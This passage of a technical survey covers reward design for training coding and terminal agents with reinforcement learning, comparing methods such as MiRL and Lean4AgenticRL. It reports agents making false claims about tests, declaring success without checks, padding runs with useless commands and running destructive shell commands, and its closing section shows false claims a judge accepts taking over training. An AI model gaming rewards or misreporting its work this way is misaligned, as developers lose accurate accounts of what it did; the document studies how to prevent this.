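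The method works in ALFWorld because more than 65% of the states there occurred more than once. If no state recurs, the method reduces to GRPO. For a coding agent, the state includes the contents of every file, so two runs that edit `parse_date` differently may never be in the same state again.

Li and colleagues make a similar comparison but define a state more loosely, as the last three actions and responses. When several runs take the same step in the same state with the same result, they replace each run's advantage for that step with the average across those runs. If all four date-parser runs begin by listing the files, that step's advantage is +1.73 in one run and −0.58 in the other three, which averages to 0. Only steps on which the runs differ keep their credit or blame. Their agent's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 81.8% to 85.2%.

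Comparing steps by purpose falls between these. Fan and colleagues compare steps by kind of action, while *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compares steps from the same stage of the work, because tool calls matched by position may serve unrelated purposes. In the date-parser task, one run's attempt to reproduce the bug would then be compared with another's, even if one came at step 2 and the other at step 7. This suits coding better than comparing steps from identical states, but something has to assign each step to a stage. If a judge labels a test run "reproducing the bug" when the agent was checking its fix, the step's advantage may be wrong even if its score is accurate.

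## Rewarding a run only if it passes and avoids a known mistake

The methods so far give each label a value and add it to other rewards or advantages, so a developer has to decide how much a lookup or a false claim is worth. A label can instead be a condition on success. Let $r_o$ be 1 if a run passes the tests, and $r_e$ be 1 if a judge finds that the agent avoided a particular mistake. The reward is then

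$$R = r_o \times r_e$$

An agent that fails the task gets no reward for behaving well, so the 40 needless test runs in the earlier example would earn nothing. An agent that passes but makes the mistake also gets no reward. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) used this reward in *MiRL* (misbehaviour-driven reinforcement learning) to train a terminal agent, which works by typing commands into a command line. They first identified the mistakes a model kept making, then trained it from the points where it had made them.

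### Finding the mistakes that recur

Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, attempted each of 2,017 tasks twice. The tasks came from TMax, a collection of about 14,600 synthetic terminal tasks introduced in *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Each task has its own isolated computer environment and a set of tests.

A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, then looked for wrong steps. This localizer judged each step using only the run up to and including that step, so its verdicts could not depend on later steps or on whether the run passed. It had to flag any step that made failure more likely and that an experienced engineer would not have taken.

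The same larger model also served as a teacher. When the localizer flagged a step, the teacher saw only the part of the run before that step and had up to three tries to write a better step, so that the run could continue. Without a correction, one early mistake might spoil many later steps.

This process produced 12,746 flagged steps, which Claude Opus 5 sorted into types. Under its instructions, a type had to be common, and learning to avoid it in half of the examples had to help with the other half. Repeating a failed command unchanged is a good type because one habit explains every case. Running a tool on input it can't accept is too broad because each case requires a different fact about a different tool. Eight types met both requirements and together covered 52.1% of the flagged steps. A step can belong to more than one type.

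| Mistake | What the agent does | Share of flagged steps | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes false claims about tests | Runs a check that misses what it is supposed to test | 15.4% | 46.7% |
| Repeats unnecessary checks | Repeats a successful check although nothing has changed | 11.5% | 42.2% |
| Retries without fixing the cause | Runs a failed command again with no relevant change | 11.2% | 36.5% |
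| Fails to produce runnable commands | Writes text where the command should be | 5.1% | 19.4% |
| Kills processes without checking their identities | Stops programs without confirming that they are the right ones | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| Treats guesses as facts | Uses a guessed value as if it were known | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Claims success without verification | Declares success without a check, or after a failed one | 1.7% | 8.9% |
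| Prints a binary file as text | Prints an image or program file to the screen in order to inspect it | 1.4% | 6.9% |

The first type covers fewer cases than its name suggests. In one example, the agent was trying to test what a recommendation program did at a score of exactly 1, but ran it on input that gives a score of 7. The unfounded "All tests pass" in the date-parser run would instead fall under "Claims success without verification", which is much rarer.

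Most of the other flagged steps depended on a detail of one task. In one case, the agent divided by 100 when the number format required 10. Training the agent to avoid that mistake would probably not help it with other tasks.

### Restarting just before the mistake

Tian and colleagues picked 80 flagged steps of each type, 640 in all. To restart a run just before one of these steps, the trainer has to replay the earlier commands in a fresh environment. Some environments responded differently during the replay, so they dropped those, which left 219 starting points in 189 tasks.

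Training samples 16 rollouts from each starting point. In each one, the agent continues to the end of the task, and the tests determine $r_o$. A judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reads the agent's first five new steps and the definition of the mistake the original run made there. If the judge finds that mistake in any of those steps, $r_e$ is 0.

Suppose training restarts the date-parser run just before step 10, with the faulty pattern already in the code. An agent that submits at once still fails, but one that calls the function on 31/12/2026 again, finds the bug, fixes it and then submits gets a reward of 1. If the pattern were correct instead, submitting at once would pass the tests. A pass/fail reward would then reinforce the unchecked claim, but MiRL would give the run 0.

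The five-step window makes false alarms less likely to affect the reward. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, the chance of at least one wrong flag falls from 92% over 50 clean steps to about 23% over five. MiRL's judge also checks for only one kind of mistake. But the agent can repeat the mistake at the sixth step without losing the reward. In the date-parser example, it could run five harmless commands and then submit without a check.

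### What the condition changes in the update

Suppose 6 of 16 rollouts pass, and 3 of those 6 contain the mistake. Tian and colleagues compute the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Rollouts | Advantage, pass/fail reward | Advantage, MiRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pass and avoid the mistake | +0.63 | +0.81 |
| 3 pass but make the mistake | +0.63 | −0.19 |
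| 10 fail | −0.38 | −0.19 |

Pass/fail training would make all six passing runs more likely. If the reward also requires avoiding the mistake, the three that passed but made the mistake become less likely, and the other three are reinforced more strongly.

The developer no longer has to choose the size of a penalty, but the condition still imposes one, because a pass with the mistake gets the same reward as a failure. A strategy that passes 60% of the time and makes the mistake in half of those passes has an average reward of 0.30. A more careful strategy that passes 45% of the time, with the mistake in a tenth of its passes, has a higher average reward of about 0.41, despite solving fewer tasks. That may suit a developer who cares about the behaviour for its own sake. If the mistake usually causes failure, avoiding it should also raise the pass rate.

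If a program can check a condition, no language model is needed. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents with a reward based mainly on how good the final answer is, but sets the reward to 0 if the agent makes more than one tool call in any round.

The condition can also be reversed, so that step rewards count only if the run reaches a certain outcome. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a coding agent with small rewards for steps such as correctly formatted tool calls. When they simply added these to the outcome reward, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agent completed fell from 47.6% to 1.4% within 100 updates. Withholding the step rewards from runs without a real patch prevented this collapse, and the share rose to 93.8% after 75 updates. However, completing a task did not require solving it,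 and the agent solved only 0.2% of the tasks both before and after.

### Results against four other methods

Tian and colleagues tested the trained models on Terminal-Bench Lite, which has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89. They mainly compared MiRL with TMax-4B, which Ivison and colleagues had trained from the same base model with pass/fail rewards. MiRL scored 51.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite, and TMax-4B scored 47.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the two were nearly equal, at 21.3% and 20.6%.

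MiRL used about 26,200 rollouts, including the 4,034 runs that Tian and colleagues used to find the mistakes. That is 35% of the estimated 75,900 that TMax-4B used. Both counts stop at the best checkpoint, the saved version of the model with the best test score. TMax-4B reached its best checkpoint in 200 updates with groups of 32 rollouts, and MiRL in 100 updates with groups of 16. Requiring runs to avoid a known mistake doesn't account for the difference, because Tian and colleagues also trained TMax-189 with pass/fail rewards on 189 random tasks, and it used about 26,400 rollouts. It is therefore better to compare what each method achieved with the same number of rollouts. TMax-189 scored 43.4% on the Lite benchmark.

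Two other methods also trained on 189 tasks. *PivotRL* (2026) trains on single steps taken from recorded runs, choosing those where the model sometimes acts acceptably and sometimes doesn't. It rewards any action that does the same job as the recorded one. RaR+ is Tian and colleagues' adaptation of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which scores answers against criteria written for each task. In RaR+, Gemini 3.8 Flash writes 7 to 20 criteria per task and then gives each run one rating from 1 to 10. The reward is

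$$R = w\,r_o + (1-w)\,\frac{\text{rating} - 1}{9}$$

with a weight *w* between 0.5 and 1 that Gemini sets for each task.

| Method | What earns a reward | Terminal-Bench Lite | Groups in which every rollout gets 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 32.8% | |
| TMax-4B | Passing the tests | 47.4% | 32.5% (estimate) |
| TMax-189 | Passing the tests | 43.4% | 27.3% |
| PivotRL | Acting equivalently to the recorded step | 47.2% | 25.3% |
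| RaR+ | Passing, plus the rating | 47.6% | 0.13% |
| MiRL | Passing and avoiding the mistake | 51.8% | 42.2% |

MiRL outperformed PivotRL and RaR+ but cost more, at $1,960 compared with $999 for PivotRL and $770 for RaR+. Part of the extra cost came from finding the mistakes.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether training had only made the model more consistent, as Microsoft's team concluded about ThinkingBox. They gave each model 16 attempts at every Terminal-Bench 2.1 task. TMax-4B did better than the untrained model on a single attempt, but the untrained model caught up at about 11 attempts per task. MiRL stayed ahead throughout and solved 39.3% of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts. It seems to have learned to solve some tasks that the untrained model rarely or never solved.

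### Taking the method apart

Tian and colleagues started from TMax-189 and added the parts of MiRL one at a time.

| Version | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail reward, random tasks | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Pass/fail reward, tasks where the mistakes occur | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| The same, restarting just before the mistake | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| The same, with the condition on behaviour (MiRL) | 51.8% | 21.3% |

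Choosing tasks where the model makes these mistakes lowered the Lite score by 6.0 points. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to difficulty, as the share of groups in which every rollout failed rose from 27.3% to 42.9%. Restarting at the mistake then added 7.9 points. The agent had less of each task left to complete, and it practised at a point where it was known to go wrong. Together the two changes gained only 1.9 points over random tasks, and the resulting model still scored below PivotRL and RaR+. Rewarding a passing run only if it also avoided the mistake added another 6.5 points, most of MiRL's lead over TMax-189.

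These figures depend on the order in which Tian and colleagues added the parts. They did not test the condition on runs that start at the beginning of a task, where it might help less because the mistake may never come up.

A bonus for good behaviour has not had the same effect. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a filtered set of TMax tasks. Runs in which the agent checked its work before finishing tended to succeed, so they increased the advantage of the steps where it checked. The agent then checked more often, but its scores did not improve. They conclude that checking is correlated with success but doesn't directly cause it. Their bonus also applies in runs that fail, where the check may have been useless, whereas MiRL gives its reward only in runs that pass. Because the two studies used different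 models and behaviours, we can't tell from them whether making the reward conditional on good behaviour works better than adding a bonus for it.

### Why a sparser reward did better

MiRL's reward is harder to earn than a pass/fail reward, which by itself leads to more dead groups. Suppose 10% of rollouts pass, but half of those contain the mistake. Only 5% then earn the reward, and the chance that all 16 rollouts in a group get 0 rises from 19% to 44%. In MiRL's actual training, 42.2% of groups were dead, almost the same as the 42.9% with pass/fail rewards when rollouts started from the beginning of the same tasks. MiRL's rollouts started later in the task, which probably made passing easier and offset the stricter reward.

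Because the trainer replaces dead groups, MiRL had to sample about 1.7 groups for every one it could use, compared with about 1.4 for TMax-189. But in some of the discarded groups, every passing run contained the mistake, so a pass/fail reward would have reinforced it. MiRL rewards none of the runs in such a group, so the group has no effect on training.

RaR+ has almost no dead groups because its judge rates runs on a ten-point scale and rarely gives two failed runs the same rating. But the resulting differences in reward can be very small. With *w* = 0.7, two failed runs rated 5 and 6 have rewards of about 0.13 and 0.17, which differ by 0.03 before rounding. If every other run in the group also fails with a similar rating, the training signal comes only from differences about this small, and these reflect the judge's overall impression of runs that may have 60 steps. In a MiRL group that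 isn't dead, the best and worst rewards differ by 1, and all the rollouts start from the same point.

RaR+ also does little to discourage careless passes. Since *w* is at least 0.5, a run that passes with the lowest possible rating earns at least as much reward as a failed run with the highest. If most of the group fails, the careless pass still gets a positive advantage.

This explanation fits the scores, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. MiRL and RaR+ start their rollouts from different points and also reward them differently, and the study didn't include training with RaR+'s ratings from MiRL's starting points.

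### Whether the mistakes became rarer

A higher benchmark score doesn't prove that the agent stopped making these mistakes. Tian and colleagues tested this directly for the four types that still had enough starting points. For each type, they took 20 points that had not appeared in training, sampled each model 16 times from every point, and counted how often it repeated the mistake. They used both Gemini 3.8 Flash, the judge that had determined the reward, and Qwen3.8-27B, a judge not used for the reward, to identify repeats.

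| "Makes false claims about tests" | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.7% | 29.8% |
| TMax-4B | 22.5% | 28.4% |
| MiRL | 8.1% | 11.7% |

According to both judges, MiRL also reduced unchanged retries and missing commands. The fourth type, printing binary files, was already rare and stayed at about 5%.

Pass/fail training had mixed effects on the same behaviours in TMax-4B. It almost eliminated missing commands, as expected, since an agent that issues no commands can't pass. The judges' labels conflicted on unchanged retries, with Gemini's showing a decrease and Qwen's showing an increase from 29.7% to 35.2%. Printing binary files rose from 4.1% to 21.9%. This clutters the record but may seldom make a run fail, so a pass/fail reward would do little to discourage it.

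The second judge makes it less likely that the agent merely learned to satisfy Gemini. But that judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was not entirely independent, because it was also the localizer that had flagged the mistakes. The sample is also small. If the 16 attempts from one point tend to have the same outcome, there are in effect only 20 observations per type, and the untrained model's 26.7% has a standard error of about 10 points. All the models started from the same 20 points, so the differences between them are more reliable than the individual rates.

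Tian and colleagues measured these rates only for the untrained model, TMax-4B and the finished MiRL model, so part of the drop in false claims may have come from practising at the right points rather than from the condition. They also didn't measure "Claims success without verification", the mistake in the date-parser run, so the results don't show that the agent's closing reports became more honest.

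### How large the lead is

The comparison uses one base model and one training run per method. Repeating the benchmark on a trained model shows how much that model's score varies between evaluations, but not how much scores would vary if the training were repeated.

Tian and colleagues also used Terminal-Bench Lite to select their models. For each method they trained, they took the five checkpoints with the highest smoothed training reward and kept the one with the best Lite score. Ivison and colleagues chose their checkpoint using Lite too. Because the scores are noisy, choosing the best one tends to inflate all the models' Lite results, so Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the fairer test. In 16 further evaluations on it, MiRL averaged 21.1%, TMax-4B 20.2% and RaR+ 19.7%, each with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.9 points,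 so MiRL's lead over TMax-4B could easily be due to chance, while its lead over RaR+ is a little less likely to be.

The quality of the tests in the training tasks also matters. Yao and colleagues found at least one fault in more than 60% of the TMax tasks. Ivison and colleagues then used GPT-5.6 Sol to check the whole collection. It classified the tests as too weak in 76.4% of the tasks, meaning that an agent could pass without fully completing the work. They used the same model to repair most of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest. In a revision published a week after *MiRL*, they report that a TMax-4B model trained on the repaired tasks, still with pass/fail rewards, scores 54.3% on Terminal-Bench Lite and 24.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

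Both scores are higher than MiRL's, but they come from a different test setup. The tasks have time limits, so faster hardware can raise a score, and the original TMax-4B scored 42.6% on the Lite benchmark in Ivison and colleagues' evaluation but 47.4% in Tian and colleagues'. Still, better tests may improve results as much as a judge does. The two improvements may also overlap, because MiRL's judge withholds the reward from some runs that pass weak tests even though the agent checked the wrong thing. Stronger tests would fail more of these runs without a judge. Training MiRL on the repaired tasks would show how much of its 6.5-point gain remains.

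## Stage rewards and penalties for wasted commands

MiRL's judge checks five steps for one known mistake. *Lean4AgenticRL*, the method Wang, Friedland and colleagues used to train coding and terminal agents, labels the whole run at two levels. It labels each stage by whether the stage met its goal, and a program flags individual commands that achieve nothing.

Agents that earn rewards for stages can add commands to make a stage look thorough, and the flags for wasted commands guard against this. Agents already waste many commands. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen models on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and found that 68.0% of the tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

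### How a run becomes stages

The agent explores the task and writes a plan in stages, with details such as the files it suspects and the checks it intends to run. It then carries out the plan with the record of its exploration still in its context.

A large language model translates the plan into Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The translation gives each stage entry and exit conditions and matches it to a stage in a general workflow, so that stages from different runs can be compared. For software repair, the general stages are exploring the code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix and producing the patch. Lean can check that the conditions are consistent, but it can't guarantee that they translate the plan correctly.

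A model then assigns each step to a stage. Given only that step and its neighbours, it classifies the agent as staying in the current stage, moving on or going back. Each visit to a stage gets its own label. In the date-parser run, the call at step 7 verifies a fix, and the edit at step 9 starts a new visit to the fixing stage.

The stage label β is +1 if the exit condition holds when the agent leaves the stage, and −1 otherwise. Programs check the conditions they can, and a judge assesses the rest, such as whether an edit addresses the cause of the bug. The judge must cite actions and results from the log. An agent's statement that the tests passed doesn't count as evidence that they ran.

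Wang, Friedland and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review the labels in 1,200 training runs. It rejected 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the assignments of steps to stages and 4.8% of the 5,912 stage verdicts. The researchers checked 180 of its reviews and found one mistake. Verdicts were wrong most often when the record was longer than the 16,384 tokens the judge could read at once, so labels on long stages are probably the least reliable.

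### Commands that achieve nothing

The label on a single step, γ, is −1 if the step matches one of six patterns and 0 otherwise:

- running the same command for the third time in a row
- running a command that only waits or does nothing, such as `sleep` or `true`
- printing fixed text with `echo` or a similar command
- running a script that only prints fixed text
- taking a step without any command, unless it is the last step
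- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed the environment in between

No command has a positive γ, because the agent could then increase its reward by issuing that command more often. Programs apply all six rules, so the agent can't remove a flag by justifying the command, even when the flag is a mistake. For example, an agent waiting for a long build may have good reason to run `sleep 30` and then repeat the command that checks the build's status, but the rules flag both actions.

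### What each step earns

The outcome α is +1 if the run passes the tests and −1 if it fails. A step without a flag earns

$$r = \alpha + c\,\beta$$

where *c* is 0.5 in a passing run and 0.2 in a failing one. A flagged step earns this amount or −1, whichever is lower.

| | Stage met its condition | Stage did not |
|---|---|---|
| Run passes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Run fails | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Run passes, command flagged | −1 | −1 |
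| Run fails, command flagged | −1 | −1.2 |

Among steps not flagged as wasted, every step of a passing run earns more than any step of a failing one. The stage label therefore can't outweigh the run's outcome, but a flag can. A pointless `echo` in a successful stage of a passing run earns −1, while a useful command there earns 1.5. In a failed stage of a failed run, a step earns −1.2 with or without a flag.

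These rewards apply only if none of the rollouts in the group pass or at least 75% do. In all other groups, each step earns only α. Wang, Friedland and colleagues reason that outcome rewards give a less stable training signal at the two extremes, and that limiting the process rewards to those groups makes them harder to exploit. The main experiments use 32 rollouts per group, so these rewards apply when 0 or at least 24 pass.

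The lower limit excludes a case where step labels might help. If only 1 rollout in 32 passes, rewards in that group depend only on the outcome, so training again reinforces everything the passing run did, including its useless commands.

### Comparing steps within a stage

The trainer computes a step's advantage by comparing the step's reward with the rewards of all steps from the same general stage, across all rollouts of the task. The update gives each stage of a run the same total weight, however many steps the stage took.

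Suppose all four date-parser runs fail, each spends two steps on verification, and only one run meets the condition for that stage. Its two steps receive −0.8 and the other six receive −1.2. The mean is −1.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. They would be the same if one of the four runs had passed, because normalisation cancels the small weight of 0.2, just as it cancelled the size of the airline agent's lookup reward. *SENTINEL* (2026), which trains tool-using agents with partial credit and a penalty of 0.02 for repeated calls, warns of the same effect in groups where every attempt fails.

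Training can also make a penalised command more likely, by the same arithmetic. If the run that met the condition also contains one flagged repeat, the repeat gets a reward of −1. That is lower than −0.8 but higher than the −1.2 that most steps in the group get, so the repeat's advantage is +0.53. If all four runs had passed instead, with the same stage labels, its advantage would be −2.27. The command penalty should therefore discourage wasted commands mainly on tasks that the agent usually solves.

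### Stage labels on a chess task

One task in the paper asks the agent to write a list of text substitutions that turns any chess position into all the positions White can legally reach next. The researchers labelled one attempt by each of four versions of the 27-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in training.

| Training updates | Hidden tests passed | Stages that met their condition |
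|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| 40 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| 80 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 120 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |

The outcome is −1 for the first three attempts, while the share of successful stages rises. The labels seem to track real progress here, but this is one task that the researchers picked as an illustration, and the number of stages changes from row to row.

Some positive labels went to faulty work. In the untrained model's attempt, one stage required only a file within the size limits, and it passed with a file that output an empty line for the position the agent tried. After 80 updates, the agent's final verification also counted as successful, although its program still allowed castling out of check. The agent's plan had required only that the squares between king and rook be empty and that the right to castle still exist.

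The conditions come from the agent's own plan, so a lax plan is easier to satisfy. Training rewards the planning steps only on the outcome, which limits the incentive to write a lax plan.

### Results for two model sizes

Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 160 updates and Qwen3.8-27B for 120, both on a mixture of TMax terminal tasks and software issues. They call the trained models LAR-9B and LAR-27B.

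| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 44.0% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| TMax-9B | 53.5% | 27.2% | 27.6% |
| LAR-9B | 64.2% | 32.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 83.0% | 64.7% | 69.6% |
| LAR-27B | 84.2% | 68.2% | 77.3% |

"Untrained" here means without this additional training. The smaller model's gains are far too large to be due to chance. The larger model's average gain is less certain (p = 0.044), and most of it comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

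These scores don't isolate the effect of the labels. LAR-9B leads its closest competitor, TMax-9B (the larger version of TMax-4B), by 10.7 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 1.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. LAR-9B also trained on software issues, which may explain part of its SWE-bench Verified lead.

A more direct comparison used shorter training runs of the 9-billion-parameter model, with groups of 16. On software issues, GRPO with outcome rewards improved for 15 updates, then fell back to roughly its starting level by update 20. *Lean4AgenticRL* passed GRPO's best score within 10 updates and reached 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 30. On terminal tasks, GRPO improved slowly and unevenly over 80 updates, and *Lean4AgenticRL* passed GRPO's best score within 30.

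This is evidence for the whole method, but the baseline may have been weak. Outcome-only training doesn't usually collapse after 15 updates; TMax-4B reached its best checkpoint after 200. The comparison also changes both the reward and how the trainer normalises advantages, so the stage labels may not account for all of the difference.

### Removing the command penalties

The researchers then repeated the 30 updates on software issues without γ, changing nothing else. The score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 56.0% to 49.4%, and the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than with the full method. Commands that γ would have flagged as repeats became 66.8% more common than in the untrained model, whereas the full method almost eliminated them.

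The agent had learned to satisfy the judge by running needless commands. For example, a stage might require the agent to try a fix, test it and try again, but the judge could accept several runs of the same test as meeting that requirement. During training, `echo` commands, repeated reads and placeholder commands filled the record and left less room for useful work.

Even so, 49.4% is higher than the untrained model's 44.0%. The 44.0% comes from a separate test that averaged three attempts per issue, while the short training runs had one. With 500 issues and one attempt each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 6.6-point drop and the 5.4-point gain are both imprecise, and the change in behaviour is clearer than the change in score.

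The planning format explains little of the improvement, since the untrained model scored 42.4% without a plan in stages and 44.0% with one. The paper doesn't include a version with outcome rewards and command penalties but no stage labels, which would have been more informative. The penalties alone might have produced much of the gain.

Not penalizing extra calls can cause the same trouble, even without a judge. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with tools, and in one version rewarded it only for the share of the reference solution's calls that it made. That agent averaged 18.33 calls on questions that needed an average of 3.15. Half of its calls were repeats, and in 97% of its runs it used up its budget without answering. Rewards that also counted precision, the share of the agent's calls that were in the reference solution, brought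 the number of calls to within 0.1 of the reference.

### Penalties without stage rewards

Some developers give no positive reward for individual steps. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models that receive positive reward only for passing the final check. If a tool call causes an error, the words the model wrote in that step receive −0.05. There is a penalty of 0.1 for ending a run with a malformed call, and the same penalty for stopping before a minimum number of calls. The minimum discourages the agent from stopping early to avoid errors. The description of this reward doesn't compare it with outcome rewards alone, so the models' benchmark scores don't show whether the penalties helped.

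In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks, comparing outcome rewards alone with outcome rewards plus penalties for destructive shell commands, such as deleting files wholesale. Over five training runs per method, the penalties reduced the average number of violations per attempt from 3.71 to 0.66. The agent solved about 10% of the tasks with penalties and 12% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. With penalties, it also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop in violations wasn't due to the agent doing less.

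When agents were trained with a penalty and no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent that does nothing is never penalised. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap, and advise developers to penalise specific bad actions rather than a lack of progress. *Lean4AgenticRL* gives its agent another reason to act, since an idle agent fails its stages.

The two methods differ in whether they reward individual good actions. Li and Shi pair each penalty with a small reward for the corresponding good action, and found that learning was slower and less stable without that reward. Wang, Friedland and colleagues don't reward single commands in this way. Their stage labels may serve the same purpose, but those labels depend partly on a judge.

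An agent can learn to take more disciplined steps without solving more tasks. When Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software bugs far beyond its ability, outcome rewards left its behaviour unchanged at about 1.5 productive actions per attempt. Rewards for tests and edits, with penalties for repeated errors and untested edits, raised that to 6.5 and 11.4 in two training runs. Part of the rise was expected because the reward directly encouraged those actions, and the model still solved essentially none of the bugs.

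### The share of valid tool calls

Wasted commands can also harm the agent's later performance, because they stay in the text that the model reads next. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in ALFWorld in *The Cost of Failure*. They paused runs partway, inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, and let the agent continue from the same state with the same number of actions left. The success rate fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, but by 1.9 to 3.8 points less.

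Their remedy, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping, needs no judge. The environment already reports whether each call was valid, so the trainer computes the valid share of a run's calls. It normalises this share and the outcome separately within the group, then mixes the two:

$$A = (1-\lambda)A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A^{\text{valid}}$$

The weight λ was 0.17 in ALFWorld and 0.5 elsewhere. A run without tool calls gets a share of 0, so avoiding tools doesn't raise the reward. When every run in a group fails, normalisation still magnifies small differences in the share, but λ then scales them down. *Lean4AgenticRL* applies the corresponding weight before normalisation, so it cancels out in such a group.

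This label applies to the whole run, although its evidence comes from single steps, so a failed call in an otherwise clean run can still be rewarded.

Wang, An and colleagues compared the method with outcome-only training in all six of their settings, which were two model sizes on each of three tasks: solving mathematics problems with Python, answering questions about charts using image tools, and ALFWorld. They also tried adding the valid share directly to the reward before normalisation.

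| Setting | Outcome only | Share added to the reward | Separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 50.4% | 52.5% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | 55.1% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Charts, 4 billion | 44.3% | 46.5% | 49.3% |
| Charts, 8 billion | 49.2% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| ALFWorld, 4 billion | 17.8% | 20.9% | 24.3% |
| ALFWorld, 8 billion | 31.2% | 33.6% | 41.2% |

The ordering is the same in every row, and in ALFWorld it held across three training runs per method. Adding the share to the reward probably does less because the share's influence then depends on how much it varies within a group. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.43 and the shares 0.05, the outcomes have much more influence.

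The weak baseline limits what can be concluded from the ALFWorld gains. Training lasted only 23 updates, and with outcome rewards the two models ended at 17.9% and 31.4%, almost exactly where they had started. Fan and colleagues' much smaller model reached 66.3% with plain GRPO over 150 rounds. The gains show that the valid share speeds up early learning, but longer training on outcome rewards alone might catch up.

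A valid call can also be useless. If eight of an agent's ten calls are valid, its share of valid calls is 0.8, and adding ten `echo` commands would raise it to 0.9. This padding would also improve the paper's main measure of waste, the fraction of the record taken up by failures. Padding is unlikely to explain the results, given the higher success rates, but a longer training run would give the agent more time to discover it.

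### Scoring every turn

*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small general-purpose agent from the recruitment company Boss Zhipin. In its last stage of training, rubrics score each turn on qualities such as the accuracy of the tool call and how much new information the turn adds. Alongside the outcome reward, these scores penalise recurring errors at the turn where they occur. A rubric for new information could catch a needless search that a validity check and a repetition rule would miss.

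During training, the rate of action errors fell by about 20%, and the score on the developers' own validation tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The developers did not train a control model on the outcome reward alone. They also restricted this stage to fairly easy tasks with short runs, which they found gave a small model larger and more stable gains than hard tasks. The five-point gain could therefore come from the outcome reward and the choice of tasks, and the rubrics may not have contributed.

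## How agents learn to satisfy the judge instead of the task

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang and colleagues penalise wasted commands because an agent might otherwise learn to satisfy the judge with commands that achieve nothing. Researchers call this reward hacking: the agent gets a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. The agent doesn't need to understand the judge for this to happen. Training samples many runs, and a few of them contain behaviour that the judge overrates. Each update makes that behaviour more likely, so over many updates the agent produces more runs that the judge gets wrong.

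### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose a judge reads a coding agent's closing report and gives a reward of 1 if it concludes that the agent finished the task, and 0 otherwise. Before training, the agent makes an honest attempt in 70% of its runs, and 30% of those attempts succeed. In another 29% of runs, it makes a false claim that the judge recognises as false, and in the remaining 1%, it makes a kind of false claim that the judge always accepts. Each update multiplies each strategy's share of runs by $e^{0.1\bar{r}}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the strategy's average reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

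| Updates | Honest attempts | False claims the judge accepts | Average reward | Tasks solved | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1% | 0.22 | 21% | 99% |
| 50 | 64% | 30% | 0.49 | 19% | 70% |
| 100 | 6% | 94% | 0.96 | 2% | 6% |

The judge stays the same throughout, but its accuracy falls because accuracy is an average over the agent's runs, and the runs have changed. After 50 updates the reward has more than doubled while the share of solved tasks has barely moved, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

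Accuracy measured before training was also misleading in Yu's lunar-landing experiment, but there the judge assessed crashes poorly before the agent had learned to exploit anything.

### Errors that an agent can learn

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score for an answer *y* into three parts:

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

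The first part is the quality the developer cares about. *B* is the judge's systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking means that training raises the average of *B*.

An agent can't learn to exploit ε, because no behaviour reliably produces it. Suppose a yes/no judge gives the wrong label with probability *e*, whatever the run contains. A behaviour that deserves a "yes" in a share *p* of cases gets one in a share

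$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

As long as the error rate *e* is below one half, better behaviours still get better labels on average. The differences in average label shrink to 80% of their true size when *e* is 10%, and to 40% when it is 30%. At 30%, the trainer needs roughly six times as many runs to detect the same difference, but the agent has nothing to exploit.

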